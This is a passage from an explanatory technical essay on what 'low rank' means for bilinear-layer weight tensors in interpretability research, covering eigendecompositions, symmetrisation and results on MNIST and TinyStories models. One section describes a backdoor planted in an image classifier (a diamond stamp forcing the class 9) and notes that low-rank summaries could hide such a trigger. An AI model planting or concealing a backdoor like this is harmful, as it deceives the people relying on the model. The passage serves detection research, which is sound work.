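# What "low rank" means when a neural network's weight tensor is called simple

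## Weight tensors and the claim that one is simple

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how. Most layers compute weighted sums of their inputs, which a matrix (a table with rows and columns) can describe. Some layers also multiply their inputs together. Such a layer needs an array with three or more indices, because it has a separate weight for each combination of inputs at each output. This array is the layer's weight tensor.

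Layers of this kind interest researchers in interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports "interpretable low-rank structure" in the weights of such networks trained on images and on text. Roughly, a low-rank array consists of a few simple pieces, so a person has some chance of understanding it. But while "rank" has one meaning for a matrix, it has several for a tensor, and they can give different numbers for the same layer.

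### Vectors, matrices and rank

A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per entry. A direction is an arrow of length one. The dot product v·x, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, is the amount of the direction v in the vector x. The directions e₁, e₂ and so on point along the axes, and each has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

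The outer product u⊗v of two vectors is the matrix with entry uᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so a nonzero outer product has rank one. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) equals (1, 2)⊗(1, 2), so its rank is one. Changing the 4 to 4.1 raises the rank to two, although the matrix has hardly changed.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) deals with this awkwardness. It splits any matrix M into a sum

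M = σ₁ u₁⊗v₁ + σ₂ u₂⊗v₂ + …

in which the u's are directions at right angles to one another, the v's likewise, and the singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. The number of terms equals the rank, and stopping after k terms gives the closest matrix of rank k. The altered matrix above has singular values of about 5.08 and 0.02. By the definition its rank is two; for most practical purposes it is one. Trained weights carry noise and almost never have an exactly low rank, so a claim of low rank usually means that a few singular values are large and the rest small.

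If a matrix is symmetric, meaning that its entry in row j, column k equals the one in row k, column j, there is a tidier version, the eigendecomposition:

M = λ₁ v₁⊗v₁ + λ₂ v₂⊗v₂ + …

A symmetric matrix M can be written as λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the eigenvectors v are perpendicular unit vectors and the eigenvalues λ may be negative. The absolute values of the eigenvalues are the singular values. Symmetric matrices turn up whenever a function multiplies pairs of inputs. The sum of Mⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k then becomes λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …, a weighted sum of squares with no cross-terms.

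For a matrix, the smallest number of outer products that sum to it equals the number of linearly independent rows and the number of linearly independent columns, and the SVD gives this number quickly. The corresponding numbers for a tensor with three indices can differ from one another.

### The tensor of a bilinear layer

A tensor's order is its number of indices, and each index is called a mode. A vector has order one and a matrix has order two. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), extends the outer product to any order. For example, u⊗v⊗w is the third-order tensor with entries uᵢvⱼwₖ, and it counts as a rank-one tensor.

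The simplest layer with a weight tensor of order three is the bilinear layer. It applies two matrices L and R to the same input x, multiplies the two results entry by entry (the symbol for this is ⊙), and applies a third matrix D:

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Each of the products in the middle is a hidden unit. To get the tensor, follow hidden unit h through the formula. The matrix L gives it the sum of Lₕⱼxⱼ over j, and R gives it the sum of Rₕₖxₖ over k. Multiplying the two sums produces every pair of inputs once, with weight LₕⱼRₕₖ:

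(Lx)ₕ (Rx)ₕ = Σⱼ Σₖ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ xⱼ xₖ

Output i then adds up the hidden units with weights Dᵢₕ. Collecting everything that multiplies xⱼxₖ gives

yᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ,  where Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ

The weight tensor T has one output mode followed by two input modes. Its entry Tᵢⱼₖ is the strength with which inputs j and k jointly affect output i. Each hidden unit contributes one rank-one tensor, the outer product of a column of D, a row of L and a row of R, so the layer's weights already give T as a sum of rank-one tensors.

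The tensor is an exact combination of the three matrices, but it is much bigger than they are. In one of the language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, each layer has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units. The matrices hold about 3.1 million numbers and the tensor about 134 million. Practical methods therefore work from L, R and D without writing out T.

A bilinear layer as defined here can compute only products of pairs of inputs. The usual way to include constants and linear terms is to append an extra input that always equals 1, as Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) do in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* The product of x₃ and that extra input is x₃, and the derivation does not change.

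### Only the symmetrised part counts

The raw tensor T contains more than the layer's function. Since xⱼxₖ equals xₖxⱼ, the entries Tᵢⱼₖ and Tᵢₖⱼ always multiply the same quantity, and only their sum has any effect on the output. Replacing both with their average gives the symmetrised tensor:

Sᵢⱼₖ = ½ (Tᵢⱼₖ + Tᵢₖⱼ)

The averaging removes a remainder A = T − S, for which Aᵢⱼₖ = −Aᵢₖⱼ. Its contribution to output i is the sum of Aᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k. Swapping the names of j and k doesn't change the value of this sum, but it also gives the sum's negative, so the sum is zero for every input.

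Conversely, the function determines S. The input eⱼ gives Sᵢⱼⱼ at output i. Subtracting the outputs for eⱼ and eₖ from the output for eⱼ + eₖ gives 2Sᵢⱼₖ there. Two bilinear layers thus compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues rely on the general form of this fact and conclude that comparing weights is principled only after symmetrising. In *CP-MLPs*, Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) prove that symmetrising leaves the function unchanged for tensors with any number of input modes.

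Exchanging one hidden unit's row of L with its row of R usually changes T, even though the layer still computes the same function. A measure of simplicity computed from T may therefore partly reflect the arbitrary choice of which row goes in L and which in R.

A layer with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units makes a convenient running example. It computes

f(x) = (2·x₁·x₂, x₁²)

The first hidden unit multiplies x₁ by x₂ and sends the result to output 1 with weight 2. The second multiplies x₁ by itself and sends the result to output 2 with weight 1. With the output mode first, the raw tensor is

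T = 2·e₁⊗e₁⊗e₂ + e₂⊗e₁⊗e₁

and symmetrising splits the first term into two halves:

S = e₁⊗e₁⊗e₂ + e₁⊗e₂⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₁⊗e₁

Fixing the output gives a two-by-two matrix in each case:

| Output | Raw tensor T | Symmetrised tensor S |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computing 2·x₁·x₂ | rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| 2, computing x₁² | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) |

For x = (3, 5) both versions give (30, 9). The 30 comes from a single entry in the raw tensor, as 2·3·5, and from two entries in the symmetrised one, as 3·5 + 5·3. Exchanging the rows of the first hidden unit would give a third tensor, 2·e₁⊗e₂⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₁⊗e₁, which also computes the same function. So even the number of nonzero entries, two for T and three for S, depends on which tensor we choose.

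### Features, and what a measure of simplicity is for

In a language model, a single coordinate of a layer's input rarely means anything by itself, unlike in the running example, where each coordinate could stand for something. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) describes the common working assumption that particular directions in the space of activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) have particular roles in the network. These directions are called the network's features. There seem to be more features than neurons, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. The resulting overlap is called superposition.

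The standard tool for finding candidate features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on recorded activations. It has a large dictionary of directions and learns to rebuild each activation vector by adding up only a few of them. The narrower SAEs that Pearce and colleagues used had four times as many directions as activation coordinates, with 30 active at a time. People then try to label a direction by reading the texts on which it is active. For example, a direction might be active on negations such as "not" and "never".

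An SAE gives a list of features but not how a layer computes one feature from others. The weight tensor can provide that information. Suppose the input is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are feature directions and a₁ and a₂ are their strengths. Multiplying out the bilinear formula gives one term for d₁ with itself, weighted by a₁², one for d₂ with itself, weighted by a₂², and a cross-term weighted by a₁a₂. With more features, the output is still a sum over pairs. Sharkey contrasts this with an ordinary layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each weighted sum and the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once, in a way that does not split into separate terms.

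The pairs can be studied one at a time, but a dictionary of 2,048 input features has about 2.1 million of them. With as many output features, a single layer has about 4.3 billion interactions, too many for anyone to read. The language model for which Pearce and colleagues trained dictionaries of this size has only about 33 million parameters. A person could read the layer if a few strong interactions made up most of the tensor, or if a few directions accounted for nearly all of it. A measure of simplicity is meant to detect when that happens.

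A weight tensor is also attractive because it describes the layer on every possible input. Most interpretability methods run a network on a sample of inputs and look for patterns, so whatever the sample leaves out stays hidden. SAEs share this problem. Belrose and Rigg (2025) point out in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* that nobody knows how far an SAE's features reflect the model and how far they reflect the data.

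Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to read photographed house numbers, then added a backdoor by training it to classify any image stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of stamped images, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They scored several ways of comparing networks by how sharply each separated the versions from before and after the backdoor. Comparing outputs on clean images scored only 0.09. Comparing the symmetrised tensors, which requires no images, scored 0.24, and 0.43 when restricted to the part of the tensor that feeds the output for 9. Comparing outputs on stamped images scored higher, at 0.62, but requires knowing about the stamp.

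This is decent evidence that weights can reveal what a data sample hides, although the method needed a version from before the tampering to compare against. It is weaker evidence for low-rank summaries, which keep the largest pieces of a tensor and drop the rest, because a rarely used backdoor could sit in the dropped part. A bound on the error would help. For a single output, the dropped part is a symmetric matrix, and it can change the output by at most its largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) times the squared length of the input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could lead to better safety guarantees. They also concede that in deeper models their method needs meaningful output directions, which they take from SAEs, so the choice of directions still depends on data.

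### Sharkey's proposal

Sharkey's note first proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each position separately. A 2021 mathematical framework for analysing transformers covered only attention, because the nonlinear functions in MLP layers made those layers intractable, though they hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Sharkey derived the third-order tensor of a bilinear layer and used it to write a complete expression for a one-layer transformer with both kinds of layer.

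The more speculative half of the note concerns scale. If networks can represent exponentially many features, listing them all is hopeless. Sharkey compares this to a computer program, which one can understand by reading its code without tracing every possible run. Similarly, one might understand how a layer builds its features from a smaller set of parts without listing every feature.

Sharkey offered a few suggestions for how to do this "in advance of empirical results". One was to look at the largest coefficients of the tensor and see which pairs of inputs they connect. Another was to apply the higher-order SVD, which extends the SVD to tensors, and study the most influential components. A third was to rank output features by how strongly a given input feature modifies them, though later work has relied on this less. The first two differ more than is apparent from the note. Looking for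 large coefficients is useful if the tensor is sparse, with few entries that matter, and whether it is sparse depends on the directions chosen as axes. The higher-order SVD picks its own perpendicular directions and is useful if few of them are needed, even when every entry of the tensor is nonzero. Later work has similarly divided between measures of sparsity and measures of rank.

### Which networks have a weight tensor, and what it costs

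A network has an exact weight tensor if its output is a polynomial in its inputs. Bilinear layers qualify, as do layers that square each weighted sum. So does a bilinear form of attention that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, which replaces softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. Stacks of such layers also qualify, though the order of the tensor grows quickly. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so three in a row give eight input modes and one output mode. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that most state-of-the-art networks do not qualify.

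Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, describes gated layers as the norm in frontier language models. A gated layer has the same three matrices as a bilinear layer but passes one side through a nonlinear function g, giving D(g(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)). Tarasov and colleagues state that because g is nonlinear, the layer has no exact tensor of the kind a bilinear layer has.

What remains depends on the gate function g. The ReGLU layer uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. In any region of input space where the same hidden units are switched on, the layer is exactly bilinear in those units, so each region has its own tensor. With r hidden units there can be up to 2ʳ regions. The more common SwiGLU layer uses a smooth function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Arefin and colleagues expand it as an infinite power series around zero, which gives one tensor for products of two inputs,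 a higher-order tensor for products of three, and so on. They also note that g(z) − g(−z) = z for both gates. Two gated units with opposite gate directions can therefore reproduce one bilinear product exactly, and a gated layer can reproduce a bilinear one at twice the width, although a trained layer need not do so.

One can also fit a polynomial to an ordinary layer. Belrose and Rigg derive formulas for the best quadratic approximation when the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, their approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, but they had to finish the fit by gradual training on samples that imitate the digit images. The resulting tensor describes the approximation exactly, but it describes the network well only on inputs like the assumed ones, so it still depends partly on the data.

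The alternative is to build the network with bilinear layers from the start and accept whatever that costs in performance. Several experiments put a figure on it. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of roughly 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared the loss (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better):

| Setting | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
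|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes over the data. With equal training time, the gap nearly disappeared because the bilinear layer takes less compute to run.

They also converted an existing model. The function in a SwiGLU layer becomes linear when one of its parameters is set to zero, so the gate can be removed gradually. They did this to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, over 120 million tokens (word fragments) of further training, then trained it on 280 million more to let it recover. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its gates. The gap was still shrinking when they stopped, and they had tried only one schedule.

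In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models of about 500 million parameters until each reached the same loss. Swapping SwiGLU for bilinear layers made practically no difference. Replacing the attention as well, so that nearly the whole network has a tensor, took about 4% more data. That variant also had 10% more parameters and kept a normalisation step that is not polynomial. Allowing for such caveats, Riggs estimates that it is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better. In smaller runs the tensor variants did much worse. Riggs suspects the cause was the training settings, which others had tuned for standard attention at that size, but did not test this.

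*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), however, describes bilinear layers as lagging behind SwiGLU in performance and data efficiency in some settings, and proposes a different activation function to close the gap. Based on the figures above, bilinear MLP layers seem to perform a few percent worse at most when trained from scratch. But the largest of these models has only 1.1 billion parameters and was converted from an existing model, so the size of the gap in frontier-size models is still a guess.

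## The rank of one output's interaction matrix

The most direct way to get a matrix from a tensor is to take one output at a time. For a bilinear layer, this gives a symmetric matrix called the interaction matrix, and matrix rank has only one definition. When Pearce and colleagues describe trained layers as low rank, they mostly mean that these matrices have few large eigenvalues.

### From an output direction to a sum of squares

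The method starts with a choice of output direction u. This could be a single output coordinate, the direction that raises the score for the digit 5, or the direction along which an SAE reads off a feature. The amount of u in the layer's output is a weighted sum of the outputs, so its interaction matrix Q is the same weighted sum of their matrices:

Qⱼₖ = Σᵢ uᵢ Sᵢⱼₖ

Mathematicians call this step contracting the tensor with u. It doesn't require writing out S. Hidden unit h reaches the direction u with weight cₕ = Σᵢ uᵢDᵢₕ, and if Lₕ and Rₕ are its rows of L and R, then

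Q = ½ Σₕ cₕ (Lₕ⊗Rₕ + Rₕ⊗Lₕ)

As for any symmetric matrix, the eigendecomposition of Q then gives a weighted sum of squares:

u·y = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Keeping only the terms with the largest eigenvalues (in absolute value) gives a low-rank approximation.

Because of the squaring, flipping the sign of an eigenvector doesn't change its term. Only the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. Suppose an eigenvector for an image classifier has some positive pixels and some negative ones. An image that overlaps only the positive pixels or only the negative pixels gives a large term, but if it overlaps both, their contributions cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an exclusive-or.

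In the running example, output 1 computes 2·x₁·x₂ and has the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives

2·x₁·x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

For x = (3, 5) this is 32 − 2 = 30, as before. Output 2 computes x₁², which is already a single square. So the two interaction matrices have ranks 2 and 1. The raw tensor's matrix for output 1 has rank 1, so symmetrising before taking the rank changes the result.

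The rank also depends on the output direction u. For u = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix has rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0). Its eigenvalues are about 1.12 and −0.32, so its rank is 2. Every direction in this layer's output space gives rank 2, except the one that picks out output 2 alone.

### Why a single product has rank two

It may seem odd that 2·x₁·x₂, which one hidden unit computes, gets a higher rank than x₁². The reason is an identity that holds for any vectors a and b:

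(a·x)(b·x) = ¼((a + b)·x)² − ¼((a − b)·x)²

Both squares expand to include (a·x)² and (b·x)², which cancel in the subtraction. This leaves four times the product, and the factor ¼ cancels the four. The symmetric matrix of a product therefore has rank at most two, as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) also notes.

If a and b have length one and their dot product is c, then a + b and a − b are perpendicular eigenvectors, with eigenvalues (1 + c)/2 and −(1 − c)/2. For perpendicular a and b, these are ½ and −½. As a and b move closer together, the negative eigenvalue moves toward zero, and it reaches zero when they are equal and the product becomes a square.

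A product of two feature strengths is zero unless both features are present, so it acts like an AND gate. Its interaction matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, of about equal size if the two feature directions are nearly perpendicular. One eigenvector is the sum of the two feature directions, and the other is their difference. Someone looking for logic in a network who examined only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue would conclude that either feature alone raises the output, but the other eigenvector's contribution cancels that effect.

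The rank of a quadratic function's symmetric matrix is the smallest number of squares of weighted sums that can express the function, a classical fact that *Waring decompositions of the product of two quadrics* (2025) restates. But hidden units compute products, and each product can supply one positive and one negative eigenvalue. An output with p positive and q negative eigenvalues therefore needs only max(p, q) products. An interaction matrix of rank ten may need as few as five products or as many as ten, depending on the signs of its eigenvalues.

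### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format. Their network maps the 784 pixels to 512 numbers, applies one bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and computes a score for each of the ten classes. For each class, u is the direction that produces the class's score, and this gives a 512-by-512 interaction matrix. The network's first map converts the matrix's eigenvectors back into images.

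The top positive eigenvector for a digit looks like the whole digit or a stroke typical of it. For clothing, the top eigenvectors pick out edges, such as the gap between the legs of trousers. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. One of the negative eigenvectors responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke.

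Most of the 512 eigenvalues for the 5 are close to zero, but the large ones decrease gradually. The top four positive values run from 0.14 down to about 0.10, and the top four negative ones from −0.18 to −0.10. The effective rank is low in the sense that at most a few dozen eigenvalues matter, but it is higher than two or three.

The pictures can also mislead. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper on the same method, looked up which images activate each eigenvector most. For the top positive eigenvector of the digit 1, the three strongest images were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s. The terms add up without cross-terms, but a person still has to read several together to know what the output does.

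When Pearce and colleagues repeated the training five times, the top eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, with higher values for larger networks. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two unit vectors, so 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.) The earlier paper matched each eigenvector with its closest counterpart in another run and found similarities of about 0.9 for roughly the top five per digit. The similarity fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 when comparing a network of width 300 with one of width 30.

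The truncation tests give the best evidence that the remaining eigenvectors hardly matter for ordinary digits. With a network of width 300, Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit, counting positive and negative ones together, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. The later paper found similar curves for widths from 30 to 1,000. These tests only cover images like those in the test set, so they wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the discarded terms.

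Pearce and colleagues also found causal evidence that the network uses these directions. They used the eigenvectors to build masks, which are faint patterns to add to an image, without running the network or training anything. Each mask was designed to overlap with one eigenvector and with none of the others in a set of top positive ones. Masks built from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered the accuracy far more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed the network's answers towards 3.

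Similar eigenvectors appear in layers that are not exactly bilinear. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* repeats the image experiments with a gated layer and reports a similarity above 0.95 between that layer's top eigenvectors and those of a bilinear layer. The decomposition ignores the gate, so the sum of squares no longer equals the output. Belrose and Rigg decomposed their quadratic approximations of an ordinary ReLU network and tracked the top eigenvector for one class during training. A recognisable 3 emerged from noise, was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, and then picked up artefacts as the network began to overfit.

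### Noise and weight decay

A measured rank also depends on how the network was trained. Pearce and colleagues looked at two common settings: random noise added to the input images, and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training.

Without noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach, which is a sign of overfitting. Noise removes these large weights and makes the eigenvectors look more like digits. It has little effect on test accuracy, which was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% with moderate noise, and 97.2% with enough noise to distort the digits heavily. Weight decay barely changes how the eigenvectors look, but it shrinks the long tail of small eigenvalues.

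The paper appears to contradict itself on whether noise lowers the rank. Section 4.1 states that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum and cites Appendix E. Appendix E applies an effective-rank formula to networks trained with many combinations of noise and weight decay. It reports that noise "increases the number of important eigenvectors" and that weight decay reduces it. I would trust the appendix over the main text because it contains the measurement, but the conflict is unresolved.

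If the appendix is right, low rank and readability can conflict. Training with noise produces cleaner eigenvectors but more of them, while weight decay reduces their number without making them much cleaner. The main MNIST networks used a weight decay of 1.0, the strongest value in the appendix's comparison, so part of their low rank may come from how they were trained rather than from the task.

The training images also affect the rank. When the experimenters shifted the digits by up to seven pixels during training, the same stroke appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions, and the rank went up. A person would describe this as one idea, a stroke that can be anywhere in a small area, but expressing it takes several squares.

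### A circuit for "not good"

In a language model, the output directions come from SAEs. The paper's most detailed example comes from layer 4 of a six-layer TinyStories model. One SAE feature there, which Pearce and colleagues call the not-good feature, is active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. A second feature, not-bad, points in almost exactly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.975) and makes negative words more likely.

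When the interaction matrix for not-good is rewritten in terms of input features from another SAE, the strongest entries connect features for negation with features that promote negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output depends on both, as in an AND gate. The input "not", together with an expectation of "bad", shifts the prediction towards "good".

The eigenvalues fit this description. Two stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, which is the pattern the difference-of-squares identity predicts. In reverse, the identity always combines a positive and a negative square into a single product. Here that product is 1.28·(a·x)(b·x), where a and b are nearly perpendicular directions, with a dot product of about −0.03. The two eigenvectors therefore amount to one multiplication of two quantities, plausibly negation and sentiment.

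The two-eigenvector approximation has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a straight-line fit accounts for, so these figures correspond to about 44% and 58%. The other 510 eigenvalues are individually small, but together they matter a lot. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that a readable low-rank mechanism can exist in a language model, but not how common such mechanisms are.

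### Are most features low rank?

To find out how typical the example is, they measured the same correlation for many SAE features in three models: the TinyStories model and two larger ones trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. In each model, they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through and counted only inputs on which the feature was active. The average correlation was around 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily as they added more. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

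These are good results for such short summaries of a matrix that is 512 by 512 or larger, but calling the matrix "low rank" on this evidence is generous. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. Correlation also ignores scale, so an approximation that is always half the true value would score 1. The test leaves out inputs on which a feature is inactive, so it doesn't check whether the approximation wrongly predicts activity there. Pearce and colleagues justify this by saying that small activations are mostly noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain what makes a feature strongly active.

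A further experiment complicates the picture. They trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured the correlation for two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
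| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Loss recovered and the reconstruction error both changed by only about 10%, while the mean correlation more than tripled. With short training, the features fell into two groups, one that two eigenvectors approximated well and one that they approximated badly. Longer training shifted the features towards the well-approximated group.

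The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, and only the output directions changed. So the low rank depends on both the layer and the set of output directions. The first set was nearly as good as the last by the usual measures of SAE quality, but someone who had used it would have concluded that the features are not low rank.

SAE training doesn't use the layer's weights or reward low rank. If it still drifts towards directions with simple interaction matrices, those may be the directions the model really uses, which the early SAEs had not yet found. I find this fairly plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. The correlation depends on which inputs activate a feature as well as on the eigenvalues, and longer training changes both. The correlation was also still rising at the end, so its final value is unknown. Comparing the eigenvalues themselves across the five SAEs,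 and against random output directions, would help separate these explanations.

Later work by some of the same researchers gives another reason not to expect low rank by default. Dooms and colleagues trained a kind of autoencoder on activations from the language model Qwen 3.5, in which each dictionary entry is a symmetric matrix. Most of the matrices had full rank when left unconstrained. When each was forced to combine only a few base directions, five dimensions captured most of them well, but the reconstruction got worse. They conclude that the low-dimensional structure appears only when it is imposed. This doesn't contradict the earlier correlations, because their matrices describe patterns in activations, not the model's weights.

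### Choosing the output direction

The method requires someone to choose u, and even the obvious choices are not fully neutral. A digit classifier picks the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores affect its answer. Adding the same quadratic function to all ten scores would leave the answer unchanged, yet it could raise every interaction matrix to full rank. The rank for "the digit 5" therefore depends partly on how the network sets a baseline shared by all ten scores. An example in the paper shows how much the comparison between scores matters. A badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, and the network classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least.

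Subtracting a baseline from an output direction can make the eigenvectors more specific. In a one-layer TinyStories model, Pearce and colleagues first used the direction for the output word "swim" and got eigenvectors about grammar that would suit any verb. After they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, one eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as the subject of the sentence, and one with a negative eigenvalue responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles.

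In deeper networks, where the directions come from SAEs, different dictionaries may divide the same space differently. Dooms and colleagues found this with their own autoencoders. Versions that differed only in a sparsity setting shared more than 90% of the overall subspace when the settings were close, but individual entries matched only 15% to 50%. If ordinary SAEs behave similarly, a particular feature's rank may reflect the SAE's training run as much as the model.

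In a network made only of bilinear layers, the eigenvectors of the last layer can serve as output directions for the layer before, so SAEs aren't needed to find them. In a two-layer digit classifier, this usually gave one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue per digit in the second layer. But at a width of 300, each digit has up to 300 eigenvectors in the second layer, and each of those has up to 300 in the first, for a total of up to 90,000 per digit. Each additional layer multiplies the number again. Pearce and colleagues also try a higher-order SVD, which finds output directions from the weights alone.

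### What an eigenvector can hide

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, whether or not the features are. Suppose an output computes (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors are again along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The rank is two, which matches the number of squares, but neither eigenvector is a or b. If a and b were perpendicular, both eigenvalues would be 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would be equally valid eigenvectors. Features in superposition overlap, so this mismatch between eigenvectors and features is likely to be common in language models. Pearce and colleagues expect it to be worst when the rank is high.

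An eigenvector can also stand for several things at once. The top positive eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to", which can come before a verb, and to phrases about putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". In the digit classifier, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the digit 1 matched 1s with different slants. Pearce and colleagues suspect that language encourages such combinations, because any given text contains only a few of the possible features.

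A low rank doesn't guarantee that an output has few meanings, and what the layer does on real data doesn't determine the rank. Suppose only one of four features is ever present at a time, and an output computes ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)². Its interaction matrix has rank one. On every input that occurs, the output equals ¼(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²), whose matrix has rank four. A person would describe both expressions as a detector for any of four unrelated things. The first has a lower rank because of its cross-terms, which are zero whenever only one feature is present.

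### From single outputs to the whole tensor

Suppose that every output did have a low-rank interaction matrix. The whole tensor could still be complicated. Stacking the matrices Sᵢ of the individual outputs gives

S = e₁⊗S₁ + e₂⊗S₂ + …

and replacing each matrix by its eigendecomposition turns this into a sum of rank-one terms of the form λ·eᵢ⊗v⊗v. The smallest number of rank-one terms that sum to a tensor is its CP rank, so

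CP rank of S ≤ rank of S₁ + rank of S₂ + …

For the running example, the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. Pearce and colleagues give the general form of this decomposition for any set of output directions that spans the output space, with a correction for overlapping directions.

The true value can be as high as the bound. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and output i computes xᵢ². Each output's interaction matrix has rank one, but no two outputs use the same input, so the tensor needs 512 terms. A direction that mixes all the outputs has an interaction matrix of rank 512. Finding low rank in every direction of one set is therefore weak evidence of low rank in other directions.

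At the other extreme, outputs can share squares. If ten outputs are different weighted sums of the same five squares, each can have rank five, which makes the bound 50, but five terms are enough. In *A note on the simultaneous Waring rank of monomials*, Carlini and Ventura (2017) consider this kind of sharing for polynomials in general. They study the smallest set of linear expressions whose powers suffice to write every polynomial in a collection, and note that its size is at most the sum of the separate ranks and at least the rank of the polynomials' sum. The eigendecomposition can't detect sharing, because it is computed separately for each output, with a new set of perpendicular directions each time.

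For the digit classifier of width 300, the bound still allows a reduction in the number of squares. Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits make 100 squares, while the layer's 300 hidden units could produce up to 600, at two per product. The TinyStories model gets no such reduction. Two eigenvectors for each of 2,048 SAE features make 4,096 squares, as many as the layer's 2,048 hidden units can produce, and they only approximate the layer. Keeping only 512 independent features, which determine all the others, would reduce the count to 1,024. But the errors in those 512 approximations would then carry over to the remaining features, where they could be larger.

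## Flattening the whole tensor: unfolding rank and Tucker rank

The eigendecomposition handles one output at a time, so it misses any structure the outputs share. The alternative is to rearrange the whole tensor into one matrix and take the rank of that matrix. The tensor can be rearranged in several ways, which can give different ranks.

### Unfoldings

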